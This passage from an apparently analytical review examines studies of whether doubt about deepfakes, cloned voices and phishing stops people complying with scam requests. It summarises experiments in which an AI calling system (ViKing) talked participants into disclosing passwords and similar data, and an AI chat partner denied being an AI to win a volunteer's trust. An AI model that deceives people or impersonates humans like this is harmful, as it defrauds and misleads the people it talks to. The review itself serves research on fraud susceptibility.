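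Josephs and colleagues separately tested four conditions that could make deepfake videos harder to spot. Viewers caught 54.8% of the deepfakes when only one video in five was fake, 65.3% when they saw each video for just two seconds, 65.5% when the picture was degraded, and 67.4% when they had to count odd digits at the same time. When fakes were rare, viewers needed more evidence before calling a video fake, but their ability to tell fake videos from real ones did not fall significantly. The other three conditions did reduce that ability. A hurried person on a poor video link faces several of these difficulties at once, and most people encounter a much lower proportion of fakes in ordinary life than one in five.

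Loth and colleagues saw a similar pattern with text. People who judged a fragment within 34 seconds were right about its authorship 47.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for slower judgments. Accuracy at spotting fake news also fell from 71.2% on the first ten fragments to 60.9% on the third ten. Neither comparison was randomised, so people who judged quickly may have cared less, and the later judgments may have come only from people who kept going.

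People are also likely to do worse now because these studies used older fakes. Josephs and colleagues took their deepfakes from a 2019 dataset, and the most recent language model in the text experiment was GPT-4o. Current systems produce more convincing material than either.

Someone who gets a strange request from their boss also knows how the boss usually behaves, whereas a listener in an experiment who hears a short clip of a stranger's voice has only the sound to judge. The Ferrari executive, for example, had more to go on than the voice. These experiments can therefore underestimate how often people suspect a fraud, even while they overestimate how often people recognise AI.

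### Confidence is a poor guide

People's confidence seems to be of little use in deciding which doubts about a voice to take seriously. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on faces and voices. Participants did better than chance on each. They were more confident when they were right about a face, but their confidence did not track their accuracy on voices. Being good at one task did not predict being good at the other, so someone who reliably spots fake profile pictures has no particular reason to trust their judgement of a voice on the phone.

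Bhatti and colleagues found that 47% of their listeners were "very confident" about at least five of the 16 clips, despite the low scores. In the Tom Cruise experiment, the viewers who felt surest of their ability were no more likely than the others to pick out the deepfake. People were often certain of wrong answers, as they were with the phishing emails in Canfield's experiments.

The formula for an action threshold assumes that a person who feels 40% sure of fraud is in more danger than one who feels 10% sure. That assumption fails if the strength of people's suspicion about a voice is unrelated to whether it is fake. Waiting until a doubt feels strong would then not filter out false alarms, and would sometimes lead people to miss real fraud.

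### Do brains register fakes that people miss?

Some researchers suspect that people perceive more than they report. If a listener's brain responded differently to a cloned voice than to a real one, even when the listener called the clone human, part of the difficulty would be recognising what the difference meant. Arisoy and colleagues describe several earlier experiments that looked for such differences. Brain recordings differed between real and fake websites, and between genuine and forged Rembrandt paintings, though people could hardly tell them apart when asked. An experiment on fake voices found no such difference.

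Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, recorded the brain activity of 30 Mandarin speakers with scalp electrodes as they judged human and cloned sentences. The listeners then heard about 12 minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI" and judged a new set. Only after this training did the way their brain activity followed the rise and fall of the speech differ between human and cloned voices, at delays of roughly 55, 210 and 455 milliseconds. The listeners' sensitivity (d′) in recognising human speech rose from 0.38 to 0.54, but the increase was not statistically significant.

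Yang and colleagues' figures support a weaker conclusion than the gap they see between what the brain detects and what people can say. Before training, listeners' answers were somewhat better than chance while their brain responses showed no difference, so the answers were the better guide at that stage. Two other analyses of the brain recordings, one using overall signal strength and the other pattern recognition, found little even after training. An even smaller experiment, *Human Brain Exhibits Distinct Patterns When Listening to Fake Versus Real Audio* (2024), reported distinct brain activity for fakes that listeners did not consciously identify, but it recorded only two people.

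Arisoy and colleagues found the reverse in their own experiment. Their viewers were right about 80% of the time, yet neither brain activity nor eye movements differed significantly between real videos and deepfakes. They conclude that defences based on reading such signals cannot work for this kind of video. That goes too far, because if viewers could usually tell the videos apart, their brains must have registered some difference. The equipment recorded from only nine places on the scalp and did not detect it.

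Simple ratings offer more practical evidence that people can perceive a difference between real and synthetic speech without acting on it. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 Americans to mark any part of a recording that sounded artificial and to rate the voice on qualities such as how mechanical or expressive it was. Fully synthetic voices got the worst ratings by a wide margin, but listeners marked only 8.3% of the synthetic speech as fake, compared with 3.6% of the authentic speech.

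The 8.3% is a share of running time, so a listener who marked one strange word in a wholly synthetic clip got almost no credit. When Erscoi and Kinnunen pooled the listeners' marks, all five fully synthetic clips were classed as partly synthetic, so the group had detected a problem but underestimated its extent. The researchers suggest that attackers could get people to comply even when they feel that something is "off", if they never reach a decision about it. The experiment could not test this because its listeners had no request to obey or refuse.

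## Experiments that recorded both doubt and compliance

In eight experiments, researchers asked people to do something that a scammer might want and also gathered evidence about whether they had doubts. Each participant belongs in one of four groups:

| | Complied | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Doubt did not stop them | Doubt may have stopped them |
| Did not suspect | They had no doubt to act on | They refused for some other reason |

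Testing whether doubt changes what people do requires data on all four groups. None of the eight experiments gives reliable numbers for all four, but several do for one or two.

### People who doubted and complied

The clearest cases come from an experiment with a synthetic voice that was crude by today's standards. In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) invited 14 computer science students to Zoom interviews about voice assistants and privacy. Two researchers ran each interview with their cameras off. One spoke normally, while the other played synthetic clips of their own voice from a tablet near the microphone. Through these clips, the second researcher asked each student about their habits, then asked them to open a link and enter their student ID number. All 14 did so without hesitating.

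In ten of the interviews, the first researcher explained beforehand that the other was unwell. After the researchers revealed the trick, four students said something had seemed off about the voice. Wenger and colleagues report that none of the four had heard the excuse about illness. But the paper describes six students in all as having had doubts, and at least two of them must have heard the excuse. One student had thought it was "very obviously a fake voice" but decided to say nothing, having taken part in other deception studies. Another found the voice "pretty weird" but trusted the interviewers.

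All four doubters complied, but so did everyone else, possibly because the requests were too mild for anyone to refuse. A student ID number is not public, but it isn't very sensitive. Four doubters is also a very small sample. Even if only 40% of doubters in general would comply, all four would do so in about one such sample in 40.

The students also doubted the voice more than the request. Both interviewers were real researchers from the students' own department, which had circulated the invitation through its internal channels. A student who decided that the voice was synthetic would have been right, even though no criminal was asking for the ID number.

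*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger experiment that used simulated scam calls. Over one working week in March 2017, an automatic dialler called 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University without warning to staff. A recorded message, usually in a synthetic voice, claimed to come from the US tax authority or a university payroll office. People who pressed 1 were asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, and 148 of them entered at least one digit. The recording then revealed the experiment and asked whether the scam had convinced them. Of the 72 who answered, 35 said it had and 37 said it had not.

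About half of those who answered (51%) said they had not believed the call, but another 76 people who entered digits didn't answer. Including them, the share would be 25% if none of them had doubts and 76% if all of them did.

Some of the 37 had not really complied, because they acted on their suspicion by entering false digits. To protect the staff, the researchers never recorded which digits people pressed, but a few people said afterwards that they had made theirs up. Tu and colleagues subtracted all 37 from the 148 and described the remaining 111 as "possibly tricked". That assumes no doubter gave real digits, which may be as wrong as assuming that all of them did.

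The share of victims who report doubts can also be misleading. In the published counts, the tax calls got digits from 61 of 2,100 people (2.9%), compared with 87 of 900 (9.7%) for the payroll calls. Among those who entered digits and answered the question, 63% of the tax group said they had not been convinced, compared with 43% of the payroll group. Chance could explain the difference, but so could some people playing along with an obvious scam out of curiosity. Staff who recognised the scam and hung up never reached the question, so the experiment cannot show how many people avoided the scam because they doubted it.

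A doubt that someone voices before acting is better evidence than one reported afterwards. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson give an example in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*. Their callers posed as staff from campus offices and asked students for personal information. One student asked, "So what do you need my IP address for again?" but gave it later in the call. He may have been only puzzled, but hindsight can't explain his question, because nobody had yet told him the call was fake.

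### People who doubted and refused

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu and colleagues (2023) imitated a scam in which the caller claims to represent the government. The 644 participants, whose average age was 85.6, received letters, emails and phone calls from a live agent (Medical Xpress, *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults*, 2023). The experiment ran from October to December 2021 (Gotkine, *Older Adults at Risk for Real-World Impersonation Scams*, 2023). Most participants (441) neither answered the phone nor called in. Of the 203 who did, 97 questioned whether the approach was legitimate and gave no personal information.

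Yu and colleagues placed the other 106 in a "conversion" group, which combined people who expressed no scepticism with people who provided personal information. Someone who challenged the caller and then gave in therefore counts the same as someone who never doubted the caller. The group also includes people who sounded trusting but gave no information. If all 106 had voiced doubts and then given information, 52% of the sceptics would have complied. The true figure is probably far lower, because 52% assumes that nobody who spoke to the caller was simply taken in.

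In those results, voiced doubt and refusal often go together among people who engage with a caller, but doubt may not have caused the refusals. The sceptical group had the highest cognitive scores of the three. People who think more clearly may be quicker to question a caller and also less willing to give information to anyone.

The students in the experiment by Harris and colleagues had an unusually good reason for doubt, because they had agreed to receive a scam call at some point within three months. Even so, 58 of 186 (31%) gave the caller what he or she wanted. That figure sounds worse than it is:

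| Information requested | Students who gave it | Students called |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 33 | 44 |
| Postal address | 17 | 33 |
| IP address | 4 | 18 |
| Licence plate number | 3 | 16 |
| Social Security number | 1 | 58 |
| Driver's licence number | 0 | 17 |

Email and postal addresses account for 50 of the 58 successes, and students' email addresses were usually in the public campus directory. The pattern fits the action threshold, which falls as the possible loss grows. A student who thought there was a 20% chance the caller was a fraud could sensibly give an email address but refuse a Social Security number.

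The numbers for driver's licences and licence plates are harder to interpret, because the callers asked for them only while posing as the campus transport office, and about 38% of the students who got those calls had no car. The experiment also did not measure suspicion directly. A student who expects a scam call sometime in the next three months may still not suspect the one that comes. Students called in the third month were hardly more likely to comply than those called in the second (32% against 30%), so the warning's effect either did not fade between those months or had already faded.

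An experiment with an AI caller came closer to recording doubt and compliance in the same people. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested ViKing, a system that combines speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice to hold phone conversations. Each of 240 people played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls from ViKing, without knowing the caller was an AI. Two calls were harmless. In the third, ViKing tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number, all fictitious.

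ViKing got the information from 124 people (52%). Of the 116 who did not disclose it, about 60 refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off, typically by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking the caller to email the company's general address. Three gave false information. The researchers could identify it because they had supplied the real details, and they counted these calls as failed attacks.

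The researchers asked participants what they had thought of the callers before revealing that the callers were AI. When explaining why they had or hadn't shared information, 31% reported distrust or discomfort. People who shared it generally found the caller more credible than those who did not. The published statistics imply that if one person were picked at random from each group, the one who shared information would have given the higher credibility rating about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. If credibility were unrelated to disclosure, the figure would be 50%.

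This is some of the best evidence that doubt protects people, but the connection is modest. One participant who gave out the chief executive's number wrote, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing." Another found the voices "a little odd" and disclosed nothing. Participants gave their ratings after the calls, so they may have judged the caller partly by how they themselves had responded. They also filled out a single questionnaire for all three calls, and someone who distrusted the supposed delivery driver in a harmless call might have trusted the caller who wanted the password.

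### Doubts that disappeared before the request

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tracked people's doubts for longer than a single call. They studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks building an emotional bond before asking for money. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a university employee with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent that made typing errors, paused before replying and denied being an AI.

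On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of volunteers (ten people) and the human with 18% (four). The partners recommended different apps, and the volunteers had sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages, so they may have been responding to the app or to the partner they knew better. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of the result also depends on how many people installed both apps. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, but it could easily arise by chance if none of them did.

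Some volunteers briefly suspected that their AI partner was not human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Nearly all who expressed doubt then decided that it was human. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write its replies, and believed its claim to be typing between work projects. When the partner forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful.

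These volunteers resemble the Arup employee, who had suspected phishing but was reassured before he paid. A researcher should count them among those who suspected if the question is whether they ever had a doubt, but not if it is whether they had one when they installed the app. Counting them among those who suspected would make suspicion look useless, although by the seventh day most of them had no suspicion left to act on. Gressel and colleagues' overall rates do not distinguish volunteers who had doubts from those who never did.

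A familiar voice may prevent doubt from arising. For *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned the voices of volunteers, and placed scam calls that seemed to come from a number the recipient trusted. Probably no more than seven people received a call. The voice and number together were highly effective at persuading recipients to do what the caller wanted. The researchers analysed themes in participants' accounts, which are useful for understanding how such a call feels but don't provide a compliance rate for people who had doubts.

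### Suspecting the voice and suspecting the request

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the eight experiments. In it, 4,100 American adults judged scam calls by AI and human voices and said what they would do. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% said they would comply or were unsure. This share was highest, at 36.1%, for a cloned voice posing as a sister in distress. The odds of compliance with that call were 5.33 times those for a call about a MasterCard account, which implies that about 10% would comply with the MasterCard call or were unsure.

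Fewer people than this said yes, because "unsure" counted as compliance. The answers were also hypothetical, and the listeners presumably had to imagine that the voice belonged to their own sister. In a real call, fear might make people more likely to comply, or the risk of losing real money might make them less likely to. For every kind of scam, most people said they would refuse, including 63.9% of those who heard the sister.

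The caller's request aroused suspicion regardless of how the caller sounded. AI voices made a worse impression with a scam script than with a neutral one, and so did written transcripts. But in 12 accompanying interviews, several people told Heiding and colleagues that AI voices made them more suspicious than the same words did as text.

The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive listeners found the caller, whether or not they thought the voice was AI. This is reason to doubt that recognising a synthetic voice is enough to protect people. It is weaker evidence about what does protect them, because someone willing to do what a caller asks will naturally describe the caller as persuasive, so the two answers may reflect a single judgement.

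The totals also do not show that people recognised an AI and then complied. Listeners identified the AI callers correctly 70.3% of the time, so about 30% of judgements missed them. Only 16.5% of people would or might comply, so all of them could have believed the caller was human. Listeners recognised human callers as human less than half the time, so many of those who said "AI" may have been expressing a general wariness of strange calls.

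### How measuring doubt changes the answer

In the ViKing experiment, 197 of the 240 participants (82%) said after the reveal that they had recognised an AI immediately or within a few exchanges. Since 124 participants disclosed sensitive information, at least 81 of those 197 must have done so. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that suspicion fails to prevent disclosure.

Minutes earlier, before the reveal, the researchers had asked the same people whether anything about the caller's voice or manner stood out, and only 30% (72 people) called it unusual. So at least 125 of the people who later said they had recognised an AI early on had first described the voice as unremarkable, pleasant or professional. Some may have recognised a machine and not found that unusual, since many businesses use automated calls, but hindsight probably explains much of the difference between the two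 answers.

Gressel and colleagues also suspect that hindsight played a part. When they told the volunteers that one of their two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. The question may also have been easy because it told them there was an AI and left only two candidates. A volunteer who had never suspected anything could compare the two and choose the one that seemed more like a machine. Their success shows that the partners differed noticeably, but not that the volunteers had suspected the AI during the week.

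Even moderate hindsight bias could hide a real protective effect of doubt. Suppose that 40 of 100 people doubt a caller and that doubt greatly reduces compliance. If half of the people who complied without doubt later claim that they had suspected something, doubt will appear less protective than it was.

| | Complied | Refused | Share who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really had doubts | 10 | 30 | 25% |
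| Really had no doubts | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Say afterwards that they had doubts | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Say afterwards that they had none | 20 | 20 | 50% |

A researcher who relied on the later answers would conclude that doubt made no difference. Embarrassment could have the opposite effect and make doubt seem more protective than it was, if people who saw through a scam but obeyed it would rather say they were fooled. Tu and colleagues found that none of the people convinced by the tax scam gave a usable explanation, and thought that revealing the deception had made them less willing to talk.

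Asking people about doubt during the call would avoid hindsight but could create the suspicion it was meant to measure. In a separate survey of 200 people, Wenger and colleagues played pairs of clips and asked whether the same person had spoken both. One version of the survey mentioned fake speech in its title and description. That mention alone made people more sceptical and significantly changed their answers for all but one of the unfamiliar speakers.

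Participants may also comply because they have guessed that they are in an experiment, as with the student who recognised the fake voice and kept quiet. Someone who expects to lose nothing by obeying has little reason to refuse, even if almost certain that the voice is fake. That student counts as having suspected and complied, but the case is not evidence that people obey callers they believe are criminals.

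The same problem affects the experiments that told people more in advance. The students whom Harris and colleagues called knew that researchers would try to deceive them, so some may have recognised the call and given a harmless email address to be helpful. ViKing's participants were paid to play a part with made-up information, and had agreed in general to take part in studies that used deception. The university staff whom Tu and colleagues called had no such reason to play along, so their behaviour was more realistic. However, the researchers had to ask them about doubt afterwards.

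Another approach is to make some people more suspicious than others and compare what they do, without asking anyone about their doubts. ViKing's participants came in four groups of 60, each given stronger instructions than the last. The first group was told only to be professional, while the fourth was told that phone scammers had already attacked the company and that protecting its information was their responsibility. The number who disclosed information fell from 46 in the first group to 35, 23 and then 20. This suggests that greater suspicion changes behaviour, but the instructions also gave the later groups a rule to follow. Someone can refuse to read out a password because the rules forbid it, without suspecting the caller. The researchers also ran the groups one after another instead of assigning people to them at random.

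The excuse about illness in Wenger and colleagues' interviews had the opposite effect, because it gave students an innocent explanation for the odd voice. Most of the doubts seem to have come from the four students who did not hear the excuse, yet they complied just as readily as the other ten. The two experiments' results may differ because so little was at stake in the interviews, or because ViKing's participants had clear permission to refuse, but neither experiment varied suspicion on its own.

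### Which groups the experiments can count

The table gives the number of people in each group, or the range that the published totals allow. ViKing appears twice because its outcome depends on what counts as doubt.

| Experiment and sign of doubt | Doubted and complied | Doubted and refused | No doubt, complied | No doubt, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues: found the voice odd | 4–6 | 0 | 8–10 | 0 |
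| Tu and colleagues: said they were not convinced | Up to 37 of those who answered | Unknown | 35 of those who answered | Unknown |
| Yu and colleagues: questioned the caller | 0–106 | 97 | 0–106 | 0–106 |
| Harris and colleagues: questioned the caller | At least 1 | Unknown | At most 57 | Unknown |
| ViKing: reported distrust before the reveal | 0–75 | 0–75 | 49–124 | 41–116 |
| ViKing: said after the reveal that they had recognised an AI early | 81–124 | 73–116 | 0–43 | 0–43 |

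The three ranges for Yu and colleagues must add up to 106. The other three experiments do not appear because their overall results combine people who had doubts with people who did not.

Only Wenger and colleagues' results come close to filling all four groups, and nobody in their experiment refused. In the ViKing experiment, at least 81 of the 197 people who said they had recognised an AI (41%) disclosed the information, but those answers are the most vulnerable to hindsight. Answers to the earlier question about distrust are more reliable, but the totals are consistent with anything from none to all of the 75 distrustful people having disclosed. The credibility ratings make the upper end unlikely. The researchers could give the exact number, because they have each participant's answers and know what each one disclosed.

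These experiments show that people sometimes comply despite their doubts, but not that most doubters do. The best evidence of such compliance involves mild requests or people who may have entered false information. When callers asked for something more sensitive, many of the people who questioned them gave nothing.

Harris and colleagues published recordings and transcripts of all 186 calls, along with whether each one succeeded, and these may be the most promising material for a better count. A researcher could mark every call in which the student voiced a doubt before answering, then compare how often those students and the others complied. The count would miss doubts that students kept to themselves. The researcher would also need to correct for a rule in the original study that counted a call as a failure if the student's questions forced the caller too far from the script. Under that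 rule, a student who asked several suspicious questions and then gave the information anyway could be recorded as having refused.

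## What time pressure and strong emotion do to a doubt

A fraudster who demands payment by noon leaves the recipient less time to notice anything odd and less time to verify the request if something does seem odd. The deadline may also make refusing feel riskier, because a genuine deal might collapse or a relative might stay in trouble. Too little time to read can keep a doubt from forming at all, while too little time to check, or fear of the consequences of refusing, can make someone comply despite a doubt. Most experiments on "pressure" measure only its effect on reading.

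### Less time to read

In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 university students and staff to rate 36 emails, half of them phishing, from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". One randomly chosen group had five minutes in total, or about eight seconds per email. The others worked at their own pace and took around 10 to 15 minutes. The hurried group was slightly worse at telling the two kinds of email apart, with a d′ (a measure of this ability) of 1.00 instead of 1.19. For someone with no bias towards either answer, accuracy would fall from about 72% to 69%, or roughly one more mistake in 36 emails.

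That is a small effect, given that participants lost at least half their reading time. It could be larger in an ordinary inbox, since these participants knew they were looking for phishing and could win a prize for accuracy. They had no sender to contact and nothing to lose by rejecting an email, so the experiment measures the effect of reading time apart from other kinds of pressure.

Jones and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Yan and Gozu, in which people told to read carefully caught more phishing emails than people told to answer at first glance. Every email in that experiment was phishing, so the careful readers may just have been more inclined to call any email fake.

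In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025) found a larger effect with a looser deadline. They showed 170 people in China 16 online situations, half of them scams that either promised a gain or threatened a loss. The time limit for each situation was the average time an unhurried group had taken, rounded up, so an average of 36 seconds became a limit of 40 seconds.

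Most of the hurried group therefore probably had enough time. But they knew that the page would advance automatically and that missing answers might affect their payment, and they reported feeling much more pressure than the unhurried group. Their d′, averaged over the two kinds of scam, seems to have been about 0.85, compared with about 1.25 for the others. Feeling rushed may have hurt their performance more than any real shortage of time.

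The deadline made people worse at recognising scams that threatened a loss but had no significant effect with scams that promised a gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people can quickly spot an offer that is too good to be true but need longer to think through a threat. If so, a deadline makes scams hardest to recognise when the clues are subtle.

These results are less secure than those of Jones and colleagues. The unhurried group's times set the deadlines, so that group must have gone first, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Each participant judged only four scams of each kind, so individual scores are crude. The paper also describes the rating scale inconsistently, with a 4 meaning "credible" in the instructions and "fake" in the scoring. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, but it makes the numbers harder to trust.

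People can also miss a scam because they are busy, even when nobody has set a deadline. *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025) describes work by Milena Head's team at McMaster University, in which people spotted far fewer suspicious messages while analysing data or switching rapidly between apps.

### Less time to check, and more to lose by refusing

*Engineered Persuasion* asked 180 American workers whether they would open the link in each AI-written phishing email, investigate the email, delete it or report it. They chose to open the link 36.9% of the time and to investigate about a third of the time. A deadline that left no time to investigate would force many of these workers either to refuse a request that might be genuine or to comply with one they doubted.

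The participants knew that the emails were simulated phishing, and nobody hurried them, so the survey cannot show how many would have complied. It does suggest that having time to check matters to many people. A 48-hour deadline leaves plenty of time to phone the sender, but a caller who keeps the victim on the line may leave none.

The worse the consequences of refusing seem, the more doubt people need before they refuse, so a doubt that would otherwise have stopped someone may not be enough. This may partly explain why the cloned voice of a distressed sister drew the most compliance in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues. But that call combined a familiar voice with an emergency, and it differed from the other calls in several ways.

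Lyu and colleagues cite a simulation by Dong Hanchen in which time pressure made people more willing to transfer money. Willingness to transfer money is closer to compliance than a rating of an email, but the hurried participants may have been more willing to pay because they had failed to recognise the fraud.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the time available to check or the consequences of refusing. An experiment could do so by giving everyone the same message, the same time to read it and a working phone number for the supposed sender. It would then vary either the deadline for replying or the stated consequence of replying late. It would also need to record how suspicious people were before they acted.

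### Wanting more without believing more

Strong emotion might affect a decision even without time pressure. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) measured both how willing people were to buy from misleading advertisements and how much they believed the advertisements. If emotion made people more willing to buy without increasing their belief, it would be weakening the effect of doubt on their decisions rather than the doubt itself.

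The 231 participants, aged either 30 to 40 or 65 to 85, played a computer game in which they pressed a key quickly to win money or avoid losing it. The researchers rigged some rounds. To excite people, they had participants lose a fairly large sum, such as $5, and then gradually win smaller ones to the sound of clapping or a cash register. To upset people, they did the reverse, with boos and buzzers. A third group played for little or no money, without the sounds.

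After each of eight blocks of the game, participants looked for 30 seconds at an advertisement that US regulators had judged misleading, such as one for a car product that supposedly saved fuel. They then rated one of its claims and said how likely they would be to buy the product if it were available locally and cost did not matter. Everyone had the same time to look and answer, so the experiment tested the effect of emotion separately from that of time pressure.

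The table shows how far the excited and upset groups' average ratings differed from the calm group's, on seven-point scales. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Willingness to buy | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | +0.49 (0.08 to 0.90) | +0.07 (−0.32 to 0.46) |
| Upset | +0.50 (0.09 to 0.91) | +0.23 (−0.20 to 0.66) |

Both emotions raised willingness by about half a point, and neither detectably raised belief. The effects were similar in older and younger people, though Kircanski and colleagues had expected emotion to affect older people more. On its face, this is direct evidence that emotion can make people more willing to act on a claim without making it more convincing.

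This evidence is weak, however. Failing to detect a change in belief does not show that belief stayed the same, and the interval for the upset group includes a rise in belief larger than the measured rise in willingness. If the two ratings varied independently, chance could easily explain the difference between the effects on willingness and belief for either emotion.

The table also covers only the 139 people who reacted to the game as intended, by becoming aroused in the two emotional groups or staying calm in the third. If excitable people are keener buyers in any mood, this selection would exaggerate the effect of emotion. The people included did not differ significantly from the rest in the background characteristics the researchers measured, but the effect was weaker when the analysis included everyone. Kircanski and colleagues say they set the cutoff for a sufficient reaction in advance,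 yet they calculated it from the reactions they observed.

The question about buying has another problem. If cost does not matter, a buyer loses little when the claim is false, so doubt gives them little reason not to buy. Emotion may simply have made the products more attractive. That could matter in a real scam too, because someone who badly wants a product gives up more by refusing a genuine offer and so has a higher action threshold. But the experiment does not show that people would pay real money for something they doubted.

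The study also does not show what fear does. The rigged losses may have made people angry, frustrated or sad, and the researchers did not ask which. They cite earlier work in which anger made people more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them, while fear had the opposite effects. So a frightened parent on the phone may respond quite differently from someone annoyed by a game.

In another experiment on emotional appeals, larger donations did go with greater belief. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation* reports that older adults believed emotional pleas more readily than younger adults did, and that this was associated with larger donations to murderers who were lying. Even so, both age groups gave the liars similar amounts, about $31. The link between belief and donations fits the usual explanation of fraud, that people pay because they believe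 the story.

Emotion may also stop people from noticing the signs of a fake, in which case they have no doubt to override. Kircanski and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues which found that people who paid more attention to a phishing email's emotional triggers thought less about the email, paid less attention to signs of deception and were more likely to respond.

### Pressure in real inboxes and real scams

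Phishing emails that make threats can draw far more clicks than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier experiments, including one with 7,225 students in which a threat about course registration drew clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3%. Registration matters to nearly every student, though, so the email may have succeeded because it was relevant rather than alarming.

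In the simulated scam calls by Tu and colleagues, scripts that relied on fear and scripts that offered a reward did not differ significantly in how often they succeeded. This fits the similar effects of excitement and upset on willingness to buy. Emotion may still have influenced the calls, because both kinds of script tried to arouse it.

People seem to differ in which phishing tactics work on them. Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large university, in which 19,341 employees received 192,840 emails. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking on one email also seemed to make a click on the next more likely, especially when the two used similar persuasion cues. An average effect of urgency may therefore combine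 the responses of people who repeatedly respond to it and people it puts off.

A survey of job scams appears to link urgency to payment. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams*, Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 91 people through university channels, 37 of whom had encountered a suspicious job or internship offer in the past year. Of those 37, 11 had faced urgency or time pressure, and four of them paid. None of the other 26 did. A split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 200 times.

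But elsewhere the paper reports 16 payers among the same 37 people. If the 12 missing payers had all encountered no urgency, 46% of the people who encountered none would have paid, compared with 36% of those under pressure, reversing the pattern. The published figures do not explain the discrepancy, so the association is too uncertain to rely on.

Even a reliable association between urgency and payment could be misleading, because many job scams build up slowly. In one common type, the scammer first pays victims small amounts for simple tasks and later asks them to deposit their own money. If the urgency starts with that request, people who became suspicious and left earlier never encounter it. Urgency and payment would then be correlated even if urgency persuaded nobody.

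### When urgency creates doubt and when it overrides it

Many people regard urgency as a sign of fraud. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, reports in *The ‘Urgency Trap’* (2026) that 34% of people it polled named pressure to act quickly as the main red flag in a fraudulent email, compared with 23% each for unknown sender addresses and requests for sensitive information. But people who know this in general may still not apply it to a particular email from their boss.

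The readers in *Engineered Persuasion* were almost evenly divided over whether urgency counted for or against particular emails. Other features divided opinion much less evenly, even though the survey asked everyone for reasons on both sides. About 76% of remarks about rewards and favours were positive, compared with 6% of those about the communication channel, such as an email about something colleagues would normally discuss by phone or chat. Urgency seems unusually ambiguous, but the researchers did not vary it, so they could not measure its effect on what people said they would do.

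A deadline can make a recipient more suspicious of a request while also making refusal more harmful. Which effect is stronger depends on how much more common urgency is in fraudulent requests than in genuine ones. If urgency is six times as common in fraudulent requests and the deadline triples the harm of refusing, the recipient becomes more likely to refuse. If urgency were only slightly more common in fraudulent requests, the same deadline would make the recipient more likely to comply.

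Suppose employees would normally refuse a request once they thought it at least 25% likely to be fraudulent. If a deadline triples the harm of refusing a genuine request, that threshold rises to 50%.

| | Genuine requests are rarely urgent | Genuine requests are often urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine requests that are urgent | 10% | 50% |
| Fraudulent requests that are urgent | 60% | 60% |
| A 20% doubt becomes | 60% (refuse) | 23% (comply) |
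| A 30% doubt becomes | 72% (refuse) | 34% (comply) |

In the first office, an employee with a 20% doubt recognizes the fraud because of the deadline and would otherwise have paid. In the second, an employee with a 30% doubt would have refused without the deadline. With it, she becomes slightly more suspicious but pays. She could later truthfully tell an interviewer that the urgency had worried her.

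Urgency helps a fraudster most when they imitate someone whose real requests are often urgent, such as a chief executive closing a deal. The same demand would look stranger coming from a payroll office that works to a monthly schedule.

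## Why people set aside a doubt they admit to

People sometimes act against a doubt even when they are calm and have plenty of time. Someone reading an email alone may follow a gut feeling they know to be wrong, gamble on an offer they think is probably fake, or find an innocent explanation for whatever seemed odd. On a call or in a meeting, they may also fear giving offence or feel reassured because nobody else looks worried.

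### Knowing better and doing it anyway

People can recognise in the moment that a belief makes no sense and still act on it, as many educated adults do with superstitions. Risen (2015), in *Believing What We Do Not Believe*, calls this acquiescence and argues that detecting an error in an intuition and correcting it are separate steps. Many psychologists describe thinking as a fast, intuitive process that a slower, deliberate one can correct, and they often assume that someone who detects an error will correct it.

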